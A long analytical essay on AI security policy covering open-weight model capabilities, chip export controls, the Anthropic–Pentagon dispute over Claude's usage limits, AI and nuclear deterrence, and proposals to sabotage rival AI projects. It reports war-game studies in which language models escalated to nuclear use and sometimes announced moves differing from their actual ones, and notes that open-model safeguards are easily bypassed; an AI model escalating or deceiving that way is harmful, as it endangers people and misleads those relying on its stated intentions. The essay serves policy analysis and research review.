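The easiest way around a developer's safeguards is to run an open-weight model, which nobody can monitor or take back. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since the start of the year. On its index, which combines many tests into a single score, the average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

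Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on this index, slightly above GPT-5's 150. By then anyone could download a model about as capable overall as the best one in the trial by Hong and colleagues. The index does not measure skill in biology, so the comparison is rough.

For hacking, the estimated lag is similar or a little longer. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. The institute's earlier estimate was six to ten months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag of the next version, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months.

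A model that is only a short time behind the leaders can still be much less capable. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 to be significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. This is consistent with AISI's estimate of a short lag, because the closed models had recently improved so quickly. AISI reports that in April 2026 two of them, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps it had ever seen.

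The delay gives defenders a few months to repair their software before similar abilities become available to everyone, which may not be enough. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. The fixes were public before users received them as updates, so the model could work out each flaw from its fix while users were still vulnerable. Many criminals could afford $1,000, and for a government the expense is negligible.

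The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* points out that the safeguards on an open-weight model are easy to bypass because no one controls access to it. Defenders benefit from open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's systems breached its own. Hugging Face's chief executive argues that a defence built to stop one attack can later stop millions. A critic in the article calls this overstated, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

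The United States has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of new models, but it reportedly does not yet cover open models, according to The Next Web. Even a compulsory American review would not bind Moonshot or Z.ai, which answer to the Chinese government.

A state can do more with an open-weight model than a criminal can. It can train the model further on secret intelligence and run thousands of copies at once. It needs many chips to do this, which other governments may be able to withhold.

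### Chip export controls

Chips cannot be downloaded, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. The United States can therefore restrict other states' AI by controlling chip exports, in a way that no company can by training its model to refuse requests. Before November 2026, it required a licence to export advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, including China, for which it usually refused one.

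The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, relaxed its policy on selling AI chips to China at the start of 2026. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies to Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, and to chips of similar or lower performance. The bureau now considers each application to sell these chips to China on its merits instead of presuming it will refuse.

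An exporter of chips to China must show that the sale won't delay orders from American customers, and it may ship to China no more than half of what it ships within the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips. The Chinese buyer must check its own customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips over the internet. The existing restrictions on military use still apply. The American government is in effect asking a Chinese data centre to check its customers' identities much as an AI company checks its users'.

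It is not clear how strictly the bureau applies these conditions. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). But Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* cites a Reuters report, based on anonymous sources, that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had permission to buy more than 400,000.

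Cybernews also describes an investigation by *The New York Times* into New Matrix, one of the approved buyers. Reporters found an empty building at its address, and company records linked its owners to an investment firm under American restrictions. Two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front. In The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three unnamed people say that Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster. The government also has a financial reason to approve the sales, because Nvidia must give it 25% of the revenue.

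A Chinese company that can't buy the chips may still be able to rent them in another country. The bureau tried to close this gap in November 2026 with an interim rule, which The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) summarises. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or other restricted countries. The threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The 400,000 chips in the Reuters report amount to more than 500 times that. The United States evidently accepts some large Chinese deals, but it wants to decide on them itself, whether the company buys or rents.

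The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. It took effect on November 19, and data centres that already serve restricted customers have 90 days to get a licence. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also repeals a Biden-era measure that would have controlled exports of the most advanced models' weights. The government had never enforced that measure. At the end of 2026, American export policy focuses on chips and largely leaves companies to protect their own finished models.

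The controls have probably slowed China down, but it is hard to say by how much because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Moonshot and Z.ai came within months of the best American models while the controls were in force, and might otherwise have caught up completely.

A shortage of chips also limits how much AI a state can run, but not what it uses the AI for. A company that buys H200s to recommend products to shoppers could use them to search satellite images for an air force. The rules forbid some military uses, but an American official can't easily see which program a data centre in China is running. The controls also work only while China can't make equally good chips.

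### Conditions on military customers

American export controls don't restrain the American armed forces, which buy much of their AI from domestic companies. A supplier can try to restrain the military through its contract, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon over Claude.

The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's account of its talks with the Pentagon, as given in a court petition. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for the government. That September it insisted on being able to use the model for all lawful purposes. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

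After the talks broke down, President Trump ordered federal agencies on February 27, 2026, to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) explains that this label had historically been used for foreign adversaries, and that Hegseth's order required military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic. The company also stood to lose a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

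The Pentagon's main argument was that a private supplier should not decide how the armed forces use what they have bought. This argument has some merit, because voters can remove a government that misuses AI but not a company's board. The Pentagon also claimed that Anthropic might keep hidden access to its models and interfere with them. Anthropic replied that the two uses were unsafe and that the government was punishing it for saying so in public.

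The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so the dispute went to two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the designation under one of them was retaliation for protected speech. She also found that the government had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand. According to her order, the company had no hidden access to models in national security systems. As MeriTalk reports, she noted that days before calling Anthropic a danger, Hegseth had proposed making it supply its technology under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry for national defence.

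The appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon under the other statute on September 25. The two judges in the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions and no reason to doubt Anthropic's intentions, ETV Bharat reports. They held that a supplier's motives don't matter under this law. Anthropic acknowledges that it builds restrictions into Claude, and the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the restrictions would block work it considered necessary.

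On this reasoning, a model's refusal to do certain tasks is a safety measure when the public uses it but can make it a security risk when an army does. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Other federal agencies may still use it.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider on October 13, arguing that the judges had stretched a law against hostile foreign actors to cover every government contractor. The government opposed the request on November 18, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case,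 citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive.

Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon can choose another supplier. Contracts alone could enforce a ban on fully autonomous weapons only if every company with a good enough model insisted on it. The government would also have to refrain from using the Defense Production Act against those companies, and from running an open-weight model a few months behind the best ones.

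## How military AI affects deterrence between states

Suppliers and contracts can't reliably stop a government from using AI in war, but another government may be able to deter it from attacking. The deterring government will usually threaten to respond with conventional weapons or, if it has them, nuclear ones. Military AI could make these threats more or less effective, even if neither government mentions AI.

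### What a deterrent threat requires

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of deterrence in the 1960s. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) summarises what Schelling thought a threat needs to deter a rival. The threatening state must make clear what its rival should not do. It must be able to carry out the threat, and the rival must believe it would. The rival must also believe it will escape punishment if it complies. The threatening state also has to know what the rival values, or it may threaten something the rival is willing to lose.

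Suppose state A threatens to sink state B's fleet if B lands troops on an island. This demand is clear because A can see whether B has obeyed. A demand about AI would be harder to enforce. If A told B never to let software choose targets, A might be unable to tell whether an officer or a program had picked a given target. Lonergan notes that the United States and China have struggled even to agree on what human control of a weapon means. She thinks states are more likely to deter particular uses of AI in particular situations than military AI in general. The great powers have likewise failed to deter hacking as a whole but have had more success deterring specific attacks.

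AI could add to A's capability by helping it find and hit ships faster than B can protect them. But A also has to convince B that it has this ability. That is harder with a targeting program than with a new warship, which A can sail past B's coast, because B can't see the program from outside and a demonstration might teach B how to defeat it.

B may also doubt that A would risk a war over an island. A could reduce this doubt by deploying drones that automatically fire on any ship that crosses a certain line, because its leaders could not then back down. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites survey experiments suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible for this reason.

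But automation can weaken A's assurance. B needs to know that the drones will hold their fire if it turns its ships around. Lonergan points out that B may not believe this if A can't call the drones off, or if B isn't sure that A can. Very fast weapons create the same problem, since they may strike before anyone can stop them. Automation may therefore raise both p0 and p1, and the two increases could cancel out.

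AI might also help A's analysts work out what B's rulers value and intend, if the data are good. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, warns that governments have kept much of the history of nuclear crises secret. An AI system would learn from an incomplete record, and its users might not know what was missing. B can also supply false information. Lonergan reports Edward Geist's argument that AI may help deceivers more than it helps analysts, which would make a surprise attack on B's nuclear forces harder to plan.

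### Speed and the temptation to strike first

A government that fears losing a war within hours has a reason to make some of its nuclear decisions in advance. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, wrote about speed and deterrence in his 2019 article "When Speed Kills". His *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) explains how the danger could develop.

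Suppose two states, A and B, are fighting with conventional weapons, and both use AI to find targets and direct drones. Each wants to act before the other can respond, so each leaves more of the work to software, and the fighting speeds up. A's leaders begin to worry that B could destroy their command centres before they decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

State A can make its retaliation against state B more certain in two ways. It can adopt launch on warning, which means firing as soon as sensors report incoming missiles, or it can authorise local commanders in advance to fire. Either makes a surprise attack less attractive to B, but leaves A less time to discover that a warning is false. B then has to worry about a launch by mistake. In a crisis, each side may come to think that striking first is safer than waiting.

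In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system gave a false warning of an American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, did not believe it and reported a malfunction instead.

An example with invented numbers shows why his scepticism made sense. Suppose that a system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, only about 1% of alarms are real. In a severe crisis the daily chance might be one in 1,000, and about 91% of alarms would be real. An officer would then have much better reason to believe the system, but he might have only minutes to decide whether an alarm was among the 9% that were false.

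AI could reduce false alarms. But no large datasets of real nuclear attacks exist, so developers would have to train it partly on simulations, and an enemy might find ways to fool it. People also tend to trust machines too much, which psychologists call automation bias, so an officer in Petrov's position today might believe a false alarm from an AI system. Horowitz cites research by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people monitored a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. They did worse than people who had no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its advice even when other, fully reliable evidence contradicted it.

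Faster software can also give leaders more time. If a missile takes 20 minutes to arrive and analysts need 12 minutes to confirm the launch, a president has 8 minutes left to decide. Software that confirms the launch in 2 minutes would leave 18 minutes.

Horowitz gives several reasons to doubt that governments will hand over control of nuclear weapons. Leaders like to keep their options open, armed forces want weapons that work, and nuclear war plans already allow for a sudden conventional defeat. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the American government promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. These are good reasons not to expect a fully automatic launch, but they are less reassuring about launch on warning, in which a human has only minutes to decide and relies on evidence from a machine.

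### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Nuclear deterrence depends on the ability to retaliate after an attack, which strategists call a second-strike capability. States protect it by hiding some weapons in submarines or on moving lorries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe worried in 2019 that AI might help an enemy find these weapons, which could push the state that owns them to strike first.

On land, drones could watch for the lorries for long periods, while software combined the video with satellite images and other intelligence to track each one almost in real time. At sea, a navy could place sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to detect passing submarines. AI could then suggest where to search next.

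However, finding a lorry is much easier than destroying it. Suppose 15 minutes pass between a sighting and the arrival of a missile. A lorry driving at 40 kilometres per hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where it was seen by then. B would have to track it the whole time and correct the missile's course in flight, while A tried to hide the lorry.

B would also have to destroy all the lorries at about the same time. If A has 50 and B has a 95% chance of destroying each one, B has only about an 8% chance of destroying them all, and two or three will survive on average. Even with a 99% chance for each lorry, the chance of destroying all 50 is only 61%. These figures assume that the lorries' fates are independent, which might not be true if, for example, B broke into a radio network they all use. But B would have to be extremely confident to attack, since a single surviving missile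 could destroy a city.

The obstacles to tracking submarines are mostly physical. An underwater drone that follows a submarine has to be quiet and stay at sea for a long time, but its small size limits its power supply, and communicating under water is difficult. British and Chinese submarines should be among the easier to track because they have to go through known narrow passages. Horowitz writes that tracking even these would take so many sensors that batteries and miniature electronics would have to improve along with AI. He accepts that the danger would grow if all these technologies advanced faster than most experts expect.

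A government may act on its fears even if its submarines are safe. It might respond by putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. In 2018 Vladimir Putin described an uncrewed underwater vehicle that would carry a nuclear weapon. In theory, this weapon, now called Poseidon, could wait near an enemy's coast for years, although there is some doubt that it exists. Such vehicles could make a small nuclear power more confident that it could retaliate, and so less likely to fire first. But nobody would be on board to notice if something went wrong.

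### Signals of restraint

A state that wants to calm a crisis has to show that it is holding back, for example by keeping its bombers on the ground or turning its ships around. This works only if the rival notices the restraint and believes that the state's leaders chose it.

A program that searches for threats might list every bomber that takes off but not those that stay in their hangars. It might also misclassify a warning as preparation to attack. Zatsepina is most worried about this kind of inadvertent escalation, in which one side does something on purpose without realising how threatening it looks to the other. The software could cause it even when it works as intended.

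The risk is greater if the two sides understand deterrence differently. According to Zatsepina, Russian doctrine treats deterrence as a continuous activity that combines military and non-military pressure in peace and war. Western software might misclassify a Russian warning as the start of an attack, and Russian software could make the opposite mistake. Her argument is conceptual, and she makes no claim about how Russia uses AI in its nuclear decisions.

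Autonomous weapons also make it harder for a state to know whether a rival's leaders chose what their weapons did. Suppose one of A's drones fires on one of B's patrol boats. A's leaders may have ordered the attack, the drone may have malfunctioned, or a hacker may have taken control of it. B can't see how much the drone did by itself. If A says it was an accident, B has little reason to believe it, because A would probably say the same about a deliberate attack. If the drone doesn't fire, B also can't tell whether A's leaders decided to spare the boat or the drone failed to find it.

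Some researchers suggest that AI could also improve communication by helping governments understand a rival's motives and limits, or let leaders practise difficult decisions in simulated crises. Zatsepina argues that these benefits depend on transparent algorithms, agreed procedures and mutual trust, which rivals rarely have. This is a strong objection to systems that rivals would have to share, but a government can train its own leaders without its rival's trust.

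### Language models in simulated crises

No nuclear crisis has yet tested these ideas with modern AI, so researchers use war games. In one that RAND published in 2020, human players had autonomous systems among their forces, and the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation.

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues let language models make decisions for invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a clear pattern, and a few of the arms races ended in nuclear use. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with details of the scenario. According to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), the models in the 2024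 games at Stanford included early versions of ChatGPT and Claude and Meta's Llama-2, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested the newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 2026. Each pair played six games, and each model also played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. The models led two invented nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

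On each turn a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced a move and chose its actual move, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, and their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Payne counted the use of battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, which Gemini chose deliberately in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme nuclear option, and the game's simulated accidents turned it into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents reduced their aggression after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

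The games also showed that being believed is not enough to deter an attack, and that a reputation for keeping one's word can even invite one. GPT-5.2 usually did what it announced, but in games without a deadline it mostly announced restraint. Its opponents learned that they could safely escalate, and it lost all four of these games against other models. In games with a deadline, it was much more aggressive and won six of eight. Two copies of Claude, which found each other's threats credible, escalated to nuclear weapons by the fourth turn.

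Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* reports battlefield nuclear use in about 75% of games, rather than 95%. The difference may come from the method of counting, since a game counts towards the 95% if either side crossed the threshold, while the three models' individual rates average about 76%. Choosing any option higher on the escalation scale also counts as crossing the threshold, and some of those options were only threats. The 95% and 76% figures may therefore overstate how often a model used a nuclear weapon.

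The rules probably explain some of the aggression. On each turn, the side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game, so escalation was often a good way to win. Such experiments have nonetheless led to alarming headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI, as *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) describes. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that he can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the scenarios that contained them.

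*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a check on his results, but it is not a replication, because the models answered multiple-choice questions instead of playing a game. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers varied the wording and the country the model was advising. Eight models answered each version five times, producing about 380,000 responses. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the options ranged from no escalation to using nuclear weapons.

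Using nuclear weapons made up less than 2% of each model's answers about escalation, while threats made up 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, and it crossed Payne's threshold for battlefield nuclear use in 64% of its games. The many chances to use a nuclear weapon in each game explain only part of the gap between the studies. If GPT-5.2 had an independent 2% chance of using one on each turn, it would have done so at least once in about 28% of games of 16 turns, the average length. The rules, the pressure of a continuing crisis and the way Payne counted threats probably account for much of the rest.

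The models' advice was also inconsistent. All five answers to the same question agreed on escalation in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, a model chose a nuclear option in at least one answer and a non-nuclear option in another. The models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea, but 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear policies.

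Advice that depends on the language of the question is harder to defend. The prompt in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) puts the model under strong pressure to recommend one. The model advises the only one of two countries that has nuclear weapons, the country's leaders expect it to win, and launching a nuclear weapon brings immediate victory. Jensen and colleagues report that some models in this study recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, although the strategic situation was the same.

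These experiments can show what advice an official might get from a language model in a crisis, and whether the advice would be the same if he asked again. They are much weaker evidence about what governments would do, because a president, unlike a model, could die in a nuclear war and has to deal with generals, allies and voters before starting one. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to the same scenarios for comparison. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. An official who relied on a model's advice could still let its weaknesses affect such a decision.

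### How much AI changes deterrence

Horowitz thinks the danger depends on how well a country's trust in AI matches what the technology can do. People often trust a new technology too much at first. After it disappoints them, they may trust it too little, even as it improves, until experience brings their expectations closer to reality. He expects AI to do most harm in the early period, when an overconfident government might rely on a system that isn't ready. Too little trust is also dangerous, because officers might ignore a good system that could have exposed a false alarm.

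Horowitz gives most weight to second-strike capability. A state confident that it can retaliate has little reason to take risks with AI in its nuclear forces. He suggests that this may be why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for taking such risks. North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, may find automation more tempting because they feel more vulnerable. Dictators may also like machines because a machine can't refuse an order as a soldier might. There is hardly any evidence yet to test these predictions. If they are right, a country that uses AI to hunt its rival's submarines may end up less safe, because the rival may respond by automating its nuclear forces.

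*Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* argues that existing theories of deterrence no longer apply once machines take part in decisions, because they rely on human rationality, perception and subtle signals, which machines may disrupt. But such disruption looks more like a way for deterrence to fail than a reason to abandon the theory. Schelling's requirements still help explain why a drone that nobody can call off is dangerous, because they include assurance, which such a drone weakens.

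Others, such as Fearon, expect much less change. Lonergan compares AI to electricity and expects no single effect on deterrence, because the technology has so many uses. For deliberate nuclear attacks, the view that AI changes little seems the most plausible, because enough hidden weapons would probably survive to make an attack disastrous for the attacker. That view is less convincing for accidents and misread signals, because the ability to retaliate can't deter a war that starts by mistake.

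### Why these threats have little hold on individuals

Schelling's requirements are hard to meet against a hacker whom a government can't identify. Even if the government found him, its navy and nuclear missiles would be useless, because he has no fleet to sink and bombing his city would kill his neighbours. AI that helped the government find fleets faster would not change this.

The government can sometimes threaten the state where the hacker lives. That may work if the state knows about him and can stop him, but the threat then deters the state, not the hacker, and the state still has to use its police against him.

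As Chan warned, the hacker could still make deterrence between states fail by disguising his attack as another country's. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* considers such an attack on a country's nuclear command system. If the country's leaders also feared losing their weapons within minutes, investigators would have very little time to find the real attacker.

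## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects

States usually threaten one another over attacks, but a government could also threaten a rival that is still building an AI system the government fears. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed such a strategy in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

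### How the threat would work

*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which the three authors published in TIME the same week, describes a scenario in which China has overtaken American AI companies and is about to let AI systems take over AI research. The article calls this an intelligence recursion. Thousands of AI systems would design better ones without human researchers, and those would continue the work. A small lead might then grow into superintelligence before anyone could catch up.

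American leaders would fear that China might use the superintelligence to invent weapons that made American nuclear forces useless, or might lose control of it, which would endanger everyone. A Chinese promise to use it peacefully wouldn't reassure them much, because they couldn't be sure that China would keep its word.

The United States would first use spies and hackers to learn about the project. It could then have an insider or a hacker quietly spoil the training. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the building, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. China's leaders would know all this in advance and expect to lose the project before it was finished, so they would not start it. China could make the same threat against an American project, which is why *Superintelligence Strategy* calls the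 arrangement mutual. The paper says it is not advocating attacks.

They claim that this situation already exists, without any treaty, because AI projects are easy to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain why in more detail. The most advanced models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that a state can't easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax. The supply chains for the best chips are also so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years.

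States would still need to tell each other which projects they won't tolerate and how they would respond. They would also need cyberattacks that could stop a project without missiles, data centres far enough from cities that a strike would kill few civilians, and inspections to distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre running a chatbot.

The oddest requirement is that each state should leave its own AI projects somewhat exposed to sabotage, since heavy protection could look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Similarly, under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the superpowers limited their defences so that each could be confident it could retaliate.

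### Different tools for different actors

MAIM applies only to rival states. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend non-proliferation against rogue actors such as terrorists. They also recommend competitiveness, by which they mean that states should use AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces.

Rival states and terrorists call for different measures because a government can change different things about each. The United States can't stop China from having researchers, chips and data centres, but it may be able to influence what China's leaders do with them, because they have a country to lose. A terrorist may not care about threats, but he probably can't build an advanced model by himself, so governments and companies can try to keep one away from him by tracking chips, guarding model weights and adding safeguards. The paper's main concern is AI systems with the skills of an expert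 hacker or virologist.

Competitiveness deals with weaknesses that neither threats nor safeguards would fix. For example, most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, so "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that the United States make more of them at home in case China attacks the island.

Deterrence and non-proliferation partly conflict, because MAIM works best if each superpower can spy on the other's AI projects, while non-proliferation requires companies to protect their models from theft. Security that stops a criminal gang but not an intelligence service might serve both goals, although a gang might later steal the copy that the intelligence service took.

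Private companies also complicate the division, because they are non-state actors but build the most advanced models. A state that threatens another over its AI is in effect asking the other government to restrain its companies, which that government would do through ordinary domestic law. But David Abecassis warns in *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) that a government might let its companies press ahead because it fears that interfering would make it lose the race.

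Threatening sabotage is no use against most criminals, because someone who runs an open-weight model on a few rented chips has no data centre to attack.

### Comparison with mutual assured destruction

The two kinds of deterrence differ in almost everything except the name:

| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| **What a state threatens** | To destroy the attacker's country | To disable an AI project, and perhaps to attack other targets |
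| **When it carries out the threat** | After a nuclear attack | Before the project succeeds |
| **How visible the forbidden act is** | Sensors detect missile launches within minutes | Dangerous research may look like ordinary research |
| **Whether the victim can recover** | Hardly | Often, by rebuilding or restarting the training |

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective, including a clear line that nobody may cross, good warning of an attack, and weapons that will survive to strike back. They think MAIM has none of the seven in the same form, although they are unsure about some.

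Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test, because MAIM relies on stopping a project, not on retaliating for one. If American hackers ruin a Chinese training run, China loses the run whether or not it finds out who was responsible. Attribution therefore matters less than it does for punishment, though China could still blame the wrong country and retaliate against it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller similarly argues that threats of punishment don't easily deter saboteurs who can stay hidden.

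In some ways MAIM is closer to policing than to nuclear deterrence. Police can arrest someone for preparing a crime, just as a state would sabotage a rival's project before it produced a weapon. But a criminal code defines the offence, and a court checks the evidence before anyone goes to prison. Under MAIM, the state that feels threatened would define the offence, judge the evidence and carry out the sabotage itself.

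It is also a little unclear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation, as Wildeford and Delaney complained. In an unsigned reply under their article, someone who appears to have worked on the paper agreed that this could have been clearer. They treated MAIM as both, saying that AI projects are vulnerable now and that states should keep them that way. Delaney later restated the idea in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* as a forecast that countries will forcibly stop their rivals from racing to superintelligence.

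### Whether the winner would dominate

A state has much less reason to risk war over a rival's AI project if the project wouldn't let the rival dominate it. Wildeford and Delaney noted in 2025 that China was only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal an American model. Nuclear weapons might also continue to protect a state that fell behind in AI.

James Fearon makes this last argument at more length in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power would need an extremely complex plan to work the first time, without ever having tested it in full. The defender could use decoys, move weapons at random, keep important systems off the internet and find other ways to deliver a bomb. Even a state with a huge economic and conventional military lead couldn't safely invade such a country.

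Supporters of MAIM reply that a lead of a few months could become enormous if AI took over AI research, and that no state can base its security on the hope that this won't happen. This is a fair point about how governments think, since a government might bomb a data centre even if it is wrong about superintelligence. But if Fearon is correct, the best way to calm that government might be to convince it that its nuclear weapons still work.

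### Where to draw the line

For a threat to work, the rival has to know what not to do. Nuclear deterrence has an obvious line, because a missile is either launched or it isn't. AI improves a little at a time, and each improvement may be too small to justify an attack, a problem critics call salami slicing.

Hendrycks proposes the intelligence recursion as the line. Abecassis thinks this line comes too late and is too vague. By the time thousands of AI systems are doing research by themselves, a rival may have only days or weeks left to respond. Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that make a recursion possible, is also hard, because a model that gets better at programming in general usually gets better at programming AI. A foreign government would also know even less than the developers, who can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at a given task and can improve it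 further after training.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time for sabotage. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have never said exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

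The blackout example supports the argument less than it seems to. Nobody knows exactly how large a blackout would have to be to bring a nuclear response, but everyone would notice it, whereas a rival could start an intelligence recursion without anyone outside the company noticing. Uncertainty about whether the act has happened is a much bigger problem than vagueness about the response.

### What a rival can see

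Data centres are the easiest part of an AI project to watch, but they may not reveal much about its progress. Jason Ross Arnold gives several reasons in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. A company might make a large advance through better algorithms, without any new buildings. Arnold's example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its R1 model in January 2025. The model needed much less money and hardware than the leading American models, and senior American officials said it surprised them. The work may also be spread over many companies and sites, and a state can release false information to seem further behind than it is.

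Arnold worries that the United States might miss a real bid for superintelligence, or might attack China for stockpiling chips that were meant for an ordinary cloud service. A simple calculation shows why the second mistake could be common. Suppose American leaders think that an attack would certainly work, and that Chinese domination would be ten times as bad as the conflict the attack would cause. Attacking then looks better than waiting whenever they think the project has more than a 10% chance of leading to domination. If they put the chance at 15%, they would attack even though they thought the project was 85% likely to be harmless.

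Spying more would help, but a state can't easily distinguish a spy who monitors its AI from one who steals it. Inspections would be better, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand them. Abecassis calls this circular, because the threat works only if a state can see when its rival crosses the line, and it needs the inspections to see that. To avoid this problem, a state would have to threaten something other than dangerous AI projects, such as ordinary data centres or assets with no connection to AI.

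Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes war more likely, but they say that any race to superintelligence would have this problem and that MAIM is at least an attempt to reduce it. They are right that the danger exists without MAIM. But an explicit promise to sabotage certain projects could lead to more mistakes if governments come to believe, because of it, that they have to act quickly on weak evidence.

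Political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks that a long period in which nobody knows how far a rival has got would be more dangerous than the arrival of very capable AI itself. She suggests that a faster and more open race could be safer. But Miles Brundage, another contributor to the same collection, argues that competitors who hurry neglect safety and security. Kreps's proposal would reduce mistakes about a rival's progress only if the race became more open, which seems unlikely if both sides expect the winner to dominate.

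### What AI-assisted research changes

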